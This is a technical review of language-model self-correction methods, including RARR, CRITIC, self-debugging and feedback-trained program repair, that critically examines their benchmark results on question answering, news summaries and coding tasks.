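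The forum explanations contained little that RARR could check. They tend to contain opinions and impressions, such as what scary music sounds like to the writer, and few names or dates. RARR left 97.2% of the wording unchanged. Leaving an opinion unchanged is the right decision, even though it doesn't improve the attribution score. Other explanations needed more rewriting than RARR's limit on edits allows.

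The third set came from MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects. PaLM explained its answers to ten questions from each subject, and RARR revised the explanations. Attribution rose by 3.0 points in the humanities, 5.2 in the social sciences, 3.7 in science and mathematics, and 4.8 in the remaining subjects. RARR changed about 7% of the wording. The paper lists this figure as the share preserved, but it matches the paper's F1_AP scores only if it is the share changed.

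RARR did poorly on explanations that involve mathematical reasoning. One was about complete graphs, networks in which every point is linked to every other. The reasoning was that removing a link splits a complete graph in two, so one with 13 points must have 12 separate parts. In fact, such a graph has one part, and removing a single link doesn't split it. A search might find the definition of a complete graph, but the edit model would then have to redo the argument, which Gao and colleagues say it can't do with its current prompt.

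### Later attempts at news summaries

RARR searched the web for evidence on the news summaries, although the obvious source for checking a summary is the article it summarizes. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) tested how much this matters in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*. They ran RARR with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on summaries from SummEdits, a dataset built by making small changes to summaries. A judge model scored each revision's factuality, and an entailment model estimated how likely the revision was to contradict the correct summary.

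| Evidence given to RARR | Factuality | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model's own memory) | 62 | 40 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 49 | 40 |
| Google snippets | 56 | 32 |
| Bing snippets | 60 | 35 |
| The original article | 67 | 19 |

The original article was clearly the best evidence. Vladika and colleagues conclude that correction needs external search, but their results only partly support this. Using Google or Bing reduced contradictions, but correcting with any of the three search engines scored lower on factuality than correcting from the model's memory. The stories came from the top of Google News in 2023, so many of them may already have been in the model's training data.

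RARR could repair summaries of well-covered events. One altered summary described the media start-up Ozy as "triumphant" and "thriving" and said its founder had a scheme to sell it. Using search snippets from Bing, RARR restored the sense of the original, in which the company was struggling and the scheme was meant to prop it up. But the study doesn't report scores for the uncorrected summaries, so we can't tell how much RARR improved them overall.

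MECV, a system from August 2026, adds more sources and a second model to check each claim (Xie and Ni, 2026, *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*). It splits a summary into claims and collects evidence on each from Wikipedia, DuckDuckGo and the first 2,000 characters of the article. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, corrects the claim with a prompt adapted from RARR's. MECV can repeat this process up to three times.

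Xie and Ni report a factuality score of 82 for MECV and compare it with 60 for RARR using Bing and 67 for RARR using the original article. But they took the RARR scores from Vladika and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning RARR. MECV's score comes from a sample of 100 summaries, with Qwen-Plus as the judge. The uncorrected summaries in this sample already scored 81, so MECV raised the score by one point.

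The sample contained 43 faithful summaries and 57 with planted errors. MECV returned all the faithful ones unchanged, which is a strength because other correctors often damage sound text. On the faulty ones, factuality rose only from 67 to 69, and the estimated contradiction fell from 72 to 69. When Llama 3.3 replaced Qwen-Plus, MECV made no edits.

The averaging rule may be one cause. If one model rates a contradiction at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim stays. Xie and Ni suggest lowering the threshold, though this would lead to more rewriting.

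The human evaluation looks better. Three raters compared 50 summaries before and after correction, and average factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. This gain is hard to explain because the system left most summaries unchanged. An average rise of 0.36 over 50 summaries totals 18 points, so either a few edited summaries improved greatly or the raters gave different scores to identical texts.

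Tests with planted errors also differ from everyday use. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, checked 41,331 summaries produced by the AI features of Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. A language model compared each sentence with the original article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5% and neither supported nor contradicted 14.7%. Xia and colleagues examined 90 summaries more closely and found that outright invention was rare and that most problems were loose wording or added background.

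RARR corrects only contradictions, so with the article as evidence it would have about one sentence in 40 to fix and would leave the much larger group of unverifiable sentences unchanged. A web search could confirm some of the added background, but it might again find the wrong person or event.

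## CRITIC's loop of checking and rewriting, with a search engine for question answering

RARR makes a single pass through its evidence and changes only what a snippet contradicts. CRITIC can change more of the draft, because the model can rewrite the whole answer in every round. In the question-answering tests, CRITIC used Google Search as its tool.

### The algorithm

Gou and colleagues set out CRITIC as a short algorithm. It takes a question $x$, a language model, a set of tools and a maximum number of rounds $n$. The model first writes an answer $y_0$ from memory. Each round then has four steps, starting with $i = 0$:

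1. CRITIC picks a suitable tool $T$.
2. The model checks the current answer with the tool and writes a critique, $c_i = \text{Verify}(x, y_i, T)$.
3. If the critique finds the answer satisfactory, CRITIC returns $y_i$ and stops.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the critique, $y_{i+1} = \text{Correct}(x, y_i, c_i)$.

After $n$ rounds, CRITIC returns the answer $y_n$ without checking it. The same few-shot prompted model writes both the answers and the critiques. Gou and colleagues chose the tool for each task themselves, so their experiments did not use the first step.

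CRITIC also changed the third step for question answering. It stopped when the answer stayed the same for two consecutive corrections, or after three corrections at most. In one worked example, the draft states that the ice hockey player Maurice Richard won the Hart Memorial Trophy in 1947, the search confirms it, the critique is favorable, and the model writes the same answer again. With this rule, CRITIC doesn't have to rely on a single verdict, but even a correct first answer goes through two rounds.

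### One question, one round

A question in the paper's appendix asks which screenwriter of *Evolution* also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The model reasons that the film is *The Family Man* and answers David Diamond.

The critique begins with plausibility, meaning whether the answer is the right kind of thing. The question asks for a name and "David Diamond" is a name, so the answer passes. This check isn't demanding, and the first answer passes it in all five question-answering examples that Gou and colleagues print.

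The model then checks the answer's truthfulness. It searches for the question and gets a snippet from Wikipedia's article on David Weissman. According to the snippet, Don Jakoby wrote the story for *Evolution* and turned it into a screenplay with Diamond and Weissman. Next, the model searches for its own answer, phrased as the statement that David Diamond co-wrote *The Family Man*, and finds a page about Diamond and Weissman's writing partnership. It concludes that both men wrote the film and that the answer needs major revision.

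To correct the answer, the model rewrites its reasoning from the beginning. It now names both men as writers of *The Family Man*, adds that Weissman has credits for *Evolution*, and answers David Weissman. This matches the answer key, so the score rises to full marks.

David Diamond was an equally good answer, since the snippet credits both men with *Evolution* and the model itself found that both wrote *The Family Man*. Gou and colleagues present the change as a corrected factual error, but the new answer was better only in that it matched the answer key.

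The two searches also combine the kinds of query that Gao and colleagues compared for RARR, a neutral question and a claim. In this task, the user's question serves as the neutral query, so CRITIC doesn't have to generate one.

### Writing a new answer instead of editing the old one

Gao and colleagues designed RARR to change as little as possible, and it can correct a premise but leave the conclusion unchanged, as with Homer Simpson's fingers. CRITIC rewrites both the reasoning and the conclusion, so it has a chance to make them consistent. But it can change any amount of the text, and Gou and colleagues don't measure how much of the original is preserved. This hardly matters for a two-word answer, but it would matter for a paragraph in which most of the statements were already right.

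CRITIC also differs from RARR in its goal, which is a correct answer rather than attribution. It searches for evidence but outputs only the answer, without an attribution report.

RARR writes all its questions before it reads any evidence, whereas CRITIC's model chooses each search after reading the result of the last one. In one example, the model is asked who leads the fire service in Hertfordshire, England, and first answers Darryl Keen. A search for this answer shows that he retired in July 2021. The model then searches for his successor and finds that Alex Woodman took over in September 2021. RARR would find this only if one of its prepared questions happened to lead to a page that named Woodman.

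A revised answer can be correct even when the new reasoning is faulty. Another question asks whether the musician Badly Drawn Boy or the band Wolf Alice has more instruments per person. The model first chose Wolf Alice. During the critique, it found a snippet listing the many instruments that Badly Drawn Boy plays himself, which would have settled the matter. But it then found a list of four musicians who had played with him and concluded that his ratio was four to one. The new answer describes him as a solo act with four people, and Wolf Alice as four people with one instrument. It concludes that Badly Drawn Boy has the higher ratio, which matches the answer key, and the paper lists the case as a repair of faulty reasoning. A test that scores only the final answer can't distinguish this from a sound correction.

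### The test

Gou and colleagues drew 500 random questions from each of three datasets. AmbigNQ adapts Natural Questions, the source of RARR's factual answers, to allow several reference answers for ambiguous questions. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and HotpotQA is one of the multi-step sets from the FIDES tests. The main tests used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and the early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

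For each search, CRITIC opened only the top result and extracted up to 400 characters around the passage that Google had highlighted. RARR's four-sentence snippets are often longer, but CRITIC could try a different query when a snippet didn't help, searching up to seven times.

There are two scores. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to a reference answer. Answer F1, which has nothing to do with RARR's F1_AP, gives partial credit for shared words:

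$$\text{answer F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. On the Hertfordshire question, a correct revision lowered the F1 score. The answer key still had Darryl Keen, so the outdated first answer would have scored 1. CRITIC's revised answer named both chiefs and their dates in ten words, two of which matched the key, for a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

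The table compares CRITIC with three other ways of prompting the same models. Direct answers have no written reasoning. Chain-of-thought answers are the drafts that CRITIC corrects. ReAct alternates reasoning with searches before answering. Each cell gives exact match, then answer F1.

| Model | Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Direct answer | 36.0 / 54.6 | 70.4 / 79.3 | 24.3 / 36.6 |
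| ChatGPT | Chain of thought | 51.8 / 64.3 | 72.9 / 79.2 | 32.7 / 42.8 |
| ChatGPT | ReAct | 52.0 / 64.8 | 63.7 / 69.8 | 39.1 / 50.2 |
| ChatGPT | CRITIC | 62.0 / 74.9 | 75.1 / 81.7 | 40.3 / 52.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | Direct answer | 35.1 / 52.4 | 68.3 / 76.8 | 23.2 / 36.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | Chain of thought | 44.2 / 58.6 | 67.4 / 74.5 | 33.7 / 46.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | ReAct | 47.6 / 61.2 | 64.4 / 71.6 | 34.9 / 47.9 |
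| text-davinci-003 | CRITIC | 50.0 / 64.9 | 72.7 / 80.6 | 38.7 / 50.5 |

These scores come from running CRITIC on every answer, right or wrong. The paper also reports oracle scores, which are higher because CRITIC corrected only the answers already known to be wrong.

### Where the 7.7 points come from

With ChatGPT, CRITIC raised answer F1 by an average of 7.7 points over the chain-of-thought drafts. The gain was 10.6 points on AmbigNQ and 10.1 on HotpotQA, but only 2.5 on TriviaQA. The number of exact matches rose by a net 51 out of 500 questions on AmbigNQ, 38 on HotpotQA and 11 on TriviaQA.

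Gou and colleagues counted any answer with an F1 above 0.6 as correct. By this measure, 86.4% of ChatGPT's first answers were correct on TriviaQA, compared with 53.2% on AmbigNQ and 40.9% on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, CRITIC therefore had few errors to fix and many correct answers that it could make wrong.

CRITIC with ChatGPT only tied with self-consistency on TriviaQA, so its searches and critiques gave no advantage there over a much simpler method. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and the most common answer is chosen.

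CRITIC did better than ReAct on all three datasets, by an average of 8.2 points of F1 with ChatGPT. On HotpotQA it led by only 2.7 points of F1 and by six exact matches out of 500 questions. On TriviaQA it led by 11.9 points, mainly because ReAct scored 9.4 points lower than ChatGPT did without search. ReAct builds its answer on whatever the search returns, so a poor snippet can displace something the model knew. CRITIC starts with the model's own answer and uses the search to test it, and Gou and colleagues credit its lead to this combination of memory and evidence. They had rebuilt ReAct with their own search tool, which improved its scores, so CRITIC's lead doesn't come from ReAct having a weaker search tool.

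The best trained system had an F1 of 72.0 on HotpotQA, and none of these prompted methods came near it. But on AmbigNQ, even a direct answer from ChatGPT beat the trained system's 52.1.

### Smaller and larger models

Gou and colleagues conclude that CRITIC works better with more powerful models, since the average F1 gain was 5.6 points with text-davinci-003 and 7.7 with ChatGPT. On TriviaQA, however, the weaker model, text-davinci-003, gained 6.1 points and ChatGPT only 2.5.

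Their tests on LLaMA-2, Meta's open model of 2023, don't support the conclusion either. Each cell lists the answer F1 for chain of thought, voting and CRITIC, in that order.

| LLaMA-2 size | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 42.9 / 44.0 / 55.4 | 55.4 / 55.4 / 61.3 | 32.1 / 34.5 / 35.1 |
| 13 billion | 45.6 / 47.2 / 62.3 | 58.9 / 70.5 / 65.8 | 32.5 / 35.5 / 40.2 |
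| 70 billion | 65.2 / 61.9 / 74.1 | 75.7 / 74.7 / 77.5 | 41.4 / 46.7 / 49.6 |

CRITIC's average gain over chain of thought was 7.1 points for the smallest model, 10.4 for the middle one and 6.3 for the largest. Larger models scored higher both before and after correction. The gain could well be largest for models of middling strength, since a very weak model may write poor critiques and a strong one leaves less to correct. On TriviaQA, voting beat CRITIC by 4.7 points with the middle model. With the largest, CRITIC scored 77.5, almost the same as the 77.4 for answering directly without reasoning.

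CRITIC's results also depend on the quality of the first draft. Gou and colleagues also ran CRITIC on drafts that LLaMA-2 had written with ReAct. On TriviaQA, CRITIC raised the score of the largest model's ReAct drafts from 66.6 to 70.0, compared with the 77.5 it reached from chain-of-thought drafts. Although CRITIC can discard a bad draft, the draft still influences the second answer and can make the correction less effective.

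Newer models may leave less room for improvement. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, CRITIC raised Llama 3.1 70B's HotpotQA score by 4.3 points, slightly less than chain-of-thought prompting did.

### How much each round adds

Gou and colleagues found that two or three rounds bring most of the benefit, and that a single round brings a good part of it. Running time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so later rounds take as long as the first but bring less benefit.

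One reason is that the model in CRITIC always chooses the most probable next word in this task, so there is no random variation between rounds. If a round leaves both the answer and its reasoning unchanged, the next round starts from the same text and will tend to run the same searches and reach the same verdict. Answers that still change after several rounds are probably those for which the search keeps returning weak or conflicting evidence.

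*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) offers a formula for how accuracy changes when a model corrects itself repeatedly:

$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t(\text{Upp} - \text{Acc}_0).$$

Here $\text{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ rounds, $\text{Upp}$ is the level at which accuracy settles, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to $\text{Upp}$ by $\alpha$. If a model starts at 50%, $\text{Upp}$ is 60% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, accuracy will be 55% after one round, 57.5% after two and 58.75% after three, which is seven-eighths of the possible gain. If $\text{Upp}$ is lower than the starting accuracy, the same formula gives an accuracy that falls with every round.

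The pattern looks similar in agents that plan and carry out tasks on images. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) tested such agents, letting them try again after a failure. About 62% succeeded on the first attempt, 70% by the second, 75% by the third and 79% by the fifth. After the third attempt, the new plans mostly repeated earlier ones with small changes. These success rates are cumulative, so they cannot fall, but CRITIC's accuracy can, because a later round can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

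### The errors that remained

Gou and colleagues took a random sample of 100 HotpotQA cases and sorted the errors by hand, both in the chain-of-thought drafts and in CRITIC's final answers. They counted an answer as an error if its F1 score was 0.6 or lower.

| Type of error | Share of draft errors | Share of CRITIC's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (wrong facts or misread evidence) | 36% | 7% |
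| Faulty reasoning | 5% | 10% |
| Answer to a different question | 9% | 7% |
| Refusal for lack of evidence | 2% | 12% |
| Empty or missing answer | 18% | 5% |
| Right draft made wrong | – | 10% |
| Right answer that didn't match the key | 20% | 37% |
| Wrong answer key | 9% | 10% |
| Outdated answer key | 0% | 2% |

The first row's figures, 36% and 7%, are the percentages of errors that were hallucinations in two different sets of errors, not the percentages of drafts that contained one. The paper describes the drop as a significant reduction in hallucination, but a share can fall just because other kinds of error have become more common.

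On the full set of 500 questions, 59.1% of the drafts counted as wrong. If 36% of those were hallucinations, there were roughly 21 hallucinations per 100 answers. After CRITIC's revisions, 40.3% of the answers were exact matches, so at most 59.7% counted as wrong. If 7% of those were hallucinations, there were roughly 4 per 100 answers. The reduction is therefore real and large, though the small sample makes its exact size uncertain. The categories also make CRITIC look slightly better than it is, because the paper counts false answers that replaced correct ones separately.

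The last three rows list faults in the test, not in the answers. They make up 49% of CRITIC's errors and 29% of the drafts'. By the same conversion, genuine errors fell from about 41 to at most 30 in every 100 answers, so the improvement may be somewhat larger than the exact-match gain of 7.6 points. However, Gou and colleagues judged their own system's answers, and they checked only those counted as wrong, which left out answers like the one about Wolf Alice that matched the key for bad reasons.

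Other researchers have found similar faults in these tests. *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (2023) sorted 150 errors from three datasets, including HotpotQA, and found that some were correct answers missing from the key and others were cases where the key was wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) identified mislabeled or badly written questions in fifteen benchmarks, again including HotpotQA. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) rebuilt its answer key by hand, checking the old reference answers and every answer its systems had proposed against documents and the web. A key like this is especially important for testing a corrector that searches the web, because such a corrector will often find newer or more complete answers than the original annotators did.

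Refusals are harder to judge. One question was how many of the 23 track and field titles at the 1904 Olympics went to Americans. The draft answer was 22, but the answer key has 21. Five searches found pages about the right Games but not the number, which may have been on those pages outside the 400 characters that CRITIC used. The model then answered that it didn't know. Gou and colleagues consider this the desired behavior, and it is better for a reader than a wrong number. But a refusal and a wrong number both score zero, as they do on the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

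A more serious failing is that CRITIC made some right answers wrong. By the same conversion, this happened to up to 6 in every 100 answers on HotpotQA. The paper's example of a reasoning error shows how it can happen. The question asks, awkwardly, in which city the conference of the Tennessee Volunteers football team is based. The draft correctly answered Birmingham, where the Southeastern Conference has its headquarters. The search confirmed this, but the model decided that the draft had answered the wrong question and changed the city to Knoxville, where the team plays. Better evidence wouldn't have helped, because the model had already found the right evidence but misread the question.

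## Correcting programs with feedback from running them

In CRITIC's programming test, a Python interpreter replaces the search engine. The programs are short scripts that solve mathematics word problems. In one example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily earnings. It writes a few lines of code that set these numbers, do the arithmetic and store the result in a variable called "answer". Gou and colleagues score only that number.

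### The loop with an interpreter

The interpreter runs the first program and returns any error message along with the value of the answer variable. The model then writes a critique and a new program. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to check whether the value is possible and then go through the code a few lines at a time. The first check can catch impossible answers, such as −4 uneaten pieces of pizza.

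CRITIC allows up to four corrections and, as in question answering, stops early once the result stops changing. The model writes its corrections with some randomness so that it doesn't repeat the same program in every round.

In one problem, one party venue costs $200 plus $5 per guest for food, and another costs $25 per guest with food included. The task is to find the number of guests that makes the costs equal. The first program crashed because it used the unknown number of guests as if it already had a value. The second program ran and gave 6.67. After a critique that the number of guests must be whole, the third program gave the right answer, 10.

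The critique never identified the real mistake, which was adding the $5 to the $25 instead of subtracting it. Rounding 6.67 up to 7 would have addressed the objection, but the model also changed the sign when it rewrote the program.

### Results on three sets of problems

GSM8K has school problems that take several steps, SVAMP has simpler problems with varied wording, and TabMWP has problems that come with a table of data. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers before and after correction.

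| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72.5 → 78.2 (+5.7) | 82.0 → 83.3 (+1.3) | 75.0 → 89.0 (+14.0) |
| text-davinci-003 | 70.1 → 72.2 (+2.1) | 84.0 → 80.7 (−3.3) | 64.6 → 87.6 (+23.0) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 18.7 → 20.7 (+2.0) | 45.0 → 45.3 (+0.3) | 36.3 → 41.0 (+4.7) |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 28.3 → 30.0 (+1.7) | 66.3 → 65.7 (−0.6) | 38.7 → 48.1 (+9.4) |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 59.3 → 62.3 (+3.0) | 82.0 → 84.7 (+2.7) | 59.0 → 75.0 (+16.0) |

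The paper highlights an average gain of 7.0 points for ChatGPT, two-thirds of which comes from TabMWP. On the other two datasets, ChatGPT gained an average of 3.5 points and text-davinci-003 lost an average of 0.6. Even the TabMWP gain is weak evidence that running code helps, since ChatGPT gained 12 of its 14 points there without the interpreter.

The paper also reports two different gains for what appears to be the same experiment with text-davinci-003 on GSM8K. The gain is 2.1 points in the main table and 1.1 in an appendix table.

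### 117 programs fixed, 41 broken

Gou and colleagues sorted the errors on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems by hand. The first program was wrong on 363 problems. CRITIC fixed 117 of these but broke 41 programs that had been right, for a net gain of 76 problems, or about 5.8 percentage points. They don't name the model, but the numbers match ChatGPT's scores.

CRITIC thus fixed 32.2% of the wrong programs and broke 4.3% of the right ones. If $a$ is the share of programs that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong ones fixed and $b$ the share of right ones broken, then

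$$\text{gain} = f(1 - a) - b\,a.$$

The gain falls to zero when $a = f/(f+b)$, which is about 88% at these rates. A model that already solved 90% of problems would lose accuracy unless it fixed a larger share of its errors or broke a smaller share of its correct programs. This may partly explain why text-davinci-003 lost accuracy on SVAMP, where it started at 84%.

CRITIC risks breaking correct programs because it rewrites them even after a favorable critique. In the first worked example in its prompt, the program is judged correct, but a "better solution" still follows to improve readability.

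### Programs that run but misread the question

| Error in the first program | Programs | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread question or faulty reasoning | 281 | 75 | 26.7% |
| Impossible answer | 61 | 35 | 57.4% |
| Syntax error | 17 | 6 | 35.3% |
| Error while running | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |

Error messages are the most specific feedback an interpreter gives, but only 21 of the 363 wrong programs produced one. Of the 117 programs repaired, 7 were in this group. The repair rate was highest for programs that returned impossible answers, which the model can recognize from the value alone.

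In most cases, the program ran and returned a plausible number. One problem describes a dance class in which 20% of the students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. The program subtracted both percentages from 100 and returned 55% for hip-hop without an error. The right answer is 60%, because the 25% applies only to the 80% of students who don't take contemporary dance. The critique included a check that 55 lies between 0 and 100 and a review of the code, and it called the code correct.

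CRITIC's feedback contains nothing to compare the 55 with, so to find the mistake the model has to reread the question and understand it better than it did the first time. In this case it succeeded by luck, since the critique was favorable but the rewritten program that followed gave 60.

Fixing a program that fails to finish can also produce a plausible wrong answer. In another problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first program ran forever. The revised program calculated how many snowballs would melt but left that number out of the final calculation, so it gave 3 hours instead of 5.

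### When the task comes with tests

In the oracle setting, where only wrong programs are sent for correction, ChatGPT reached 83.9% on GSM8K. CRITIC can't do this in practice because it would need the answer key. But software often comes with a partial substitute, unit tests, which check that a function returns the expected output for a given input. A system with tests can leave passing programs alone and show the model what a failing one should have returned.

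*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this to more general code. The model writes a program, explains it in plain language, and revises it using the explanation and the results of running it. With unit tests, this raised accuracy by up to 12% on translating C++ to Python and on writing short Python functions. On database queries, which had no tests, the gain was 2% to 3%.

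In one worked example in their prompt, the task is to find customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and one marked "Shipped". The first query finds customers with either kind of order. The second requires a single order to have both labels and returns an empty table, which shows that the query is wrong. The third finds the customers with each kind of order separately and keeps those who appear in both groups.

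Chen and colleagues also report that their method can match systems that generate more than ten times as many candidate programs. This comparison is important because a repair loop always gets extra attempts. A model that starts again also gets another chance to succeed, and the tests can pick out a program that works.

### Repair or a fresh attempt?

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing the same total number independently, using GPT-4 on 300 programming challenges from the APPS collection. Writing 10 programs and repairing each failure once gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. Writing 2 programs and repairing each failure ten times gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent programs. Varied first drafts were more useful than repeated repairs of the same draft, probably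 because a varied set is more likely to include a draft that is nearly right.

The weak point was explaining the error. When human programmers explained what was wrong with GPT-4's programs, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Newer models repair more. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allowing up to four repairs raised pass rates by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on the simpler problems of MBPP. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs. The same tests provided the feedback and scored the programs, so some of the gain may come from the models seeing the expected results.

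Arimbur also compared repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval:

| Model | Repair: solved | Repair: tokens | Fresh attempts: solved | Fresh attempts: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

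Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens, but the comparison is unfair. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the other method generated five programs for every problem, even when the first one passed. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair generated 236 programs and the other method 820. Generating 236 fresh programs would have used roughly 66,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair, because the prompts don't include the old code and its error message. For the stronger models, the pass rates are a better argument for repair, although with the 70B model repair solved only four more problems.

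### Anchoring on the failed program

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) used a placebo to separate the effect of feedback from that of another attempt. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, had up to eight retries on each of 378 Python tasks. In one condition, the model received only the original task again. In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and a note that the program was wrong. In the feedback condition, it saw the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. In the last condition, it was asked to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

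| Tasks solved | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and placebo note | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Test results and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test results seem to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with its first attempt, but lower it by 6.1 points compared with simply trying again. The differences between real test results and the placebo note were too small to be statistically significant for any model size.

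Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make only small changes to it. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the model saw only the task. Adding solved examples of other tasks made no measurable difference, so prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause. Seeing the failed program also did less harm when first attempts were better. A DeepSeek model that solved 20.1% of tasks at first lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed program, while the 7B Qwen model, which started at 70.9%, lost 1.9.

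These models are much smaller than the ones people use for serious programming, so the losses may not carry over to larger models, but a proper control is still needed. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small models, also treats fresh samples as the main baseline for repair.

### How much a failed test reveals

Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 45% of those that ran but gave the wrong output. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) explains the difference with information theory. If a program has one faulty line and it is equally likely to be any of 32, finding it takes 5 bits of information, since each bit can halve the number of candidates. A crash usually happens near the faulty line, which narrows the search, but a wrong output appears only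 at the end, after the mistake has passed through the rest of the program.

Let $\tau$ be the trace, a record of every variable's value during the run, $y$ the final output and $b$ the verdict of pass or fail. For a given test, the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict, so information about the fault can only be lost along the way:

$$I(L; b) \le I(L; y) \le I(L; \tau),$$

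where $I$ is the average number of bits that each kind of feedback provides about $L$. A verdict provides at most one bit, and usually far less. If there are 1,000 equally likely corrections and the model tries one that fails, 999 remain. On the word problems, CRITIC had the output but not even a verdict.

A trace should therefore help in principle. Without one, a model has to work out the variables' values itself, and if it gets each step right 98% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of getting all 50 steps right in a 50-step program. Adnan and Kuhn tested this with four Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On tasks where five ordinary repairs had failed to correct a wrong output, they allowed up to six more programs, either written independently or repaired with the variable values added to the code as comments.

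| Benchmark | Unsolved cases | Solved by fresh attempts | Solved with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (practical tasks) | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, but the counts in the paper come to 29.5%. Part of that success came from starting again, since each run with traces began with a new program, which already solved 9.5% of the cases.

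Fresh attempts solved more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench cases that ordinary repair had failed to solve, which fits Verma's account of anchoring. Models got stuck less often with traces, which cut the share of retries with identical code from 28% to 8%. The advantage of traces over fresh attempts was largest for the 72B model, which solved 58 of its 214 cases with traces and 34 with fresh attempts. This may be because a strong model that starts again can write the same wrong program.

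Traces didn't help on competition problems, even when the model was shown the failing test. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that these programs are more often based on the wrong method or a misreading of the problem, so the trace accurately records a program that does the wrong thing. This would be the same difficulty CRITIC had with the dance class, but they didn't label the causes of failure to confirm it.

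### Training models to use the feedback

The experiments so far rely on prompting. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead trained Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning to use test results. The model had three attempts at each competition problem and saw the results of a few public tests after each failure. It received a reward of 1 if its final program passed every test, including private ones it never saw, and −1 otherwise. The private tests kept the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

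The table shows the share of problems solved with three programs, written either independently or in sequence with feedback.

| Model | Independent | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, feedback made almost no difference, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it. After training, the 70B model scored nearly 10 points higher with feedback than with independent attempts. The untrained models often repeated their previous program, while the trained ones made larger changes. When the researchers swapped in test results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer programs, so they had learned to use the content of the feedback rather than just vary their attempts.

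This is the strongest evidence that repair can beat fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation, though Gehring and colleagues measure computation in programs, not tokens. The advantage is smaller on two sets of simpler Python tasks, where the trained 70B model gained 1.8 and 4.6 points from feedback. Training also helped less when the model could generate 100 programs instead of 3, raising the 70B model's score on the competition problems from 50.3% to 54.5%.

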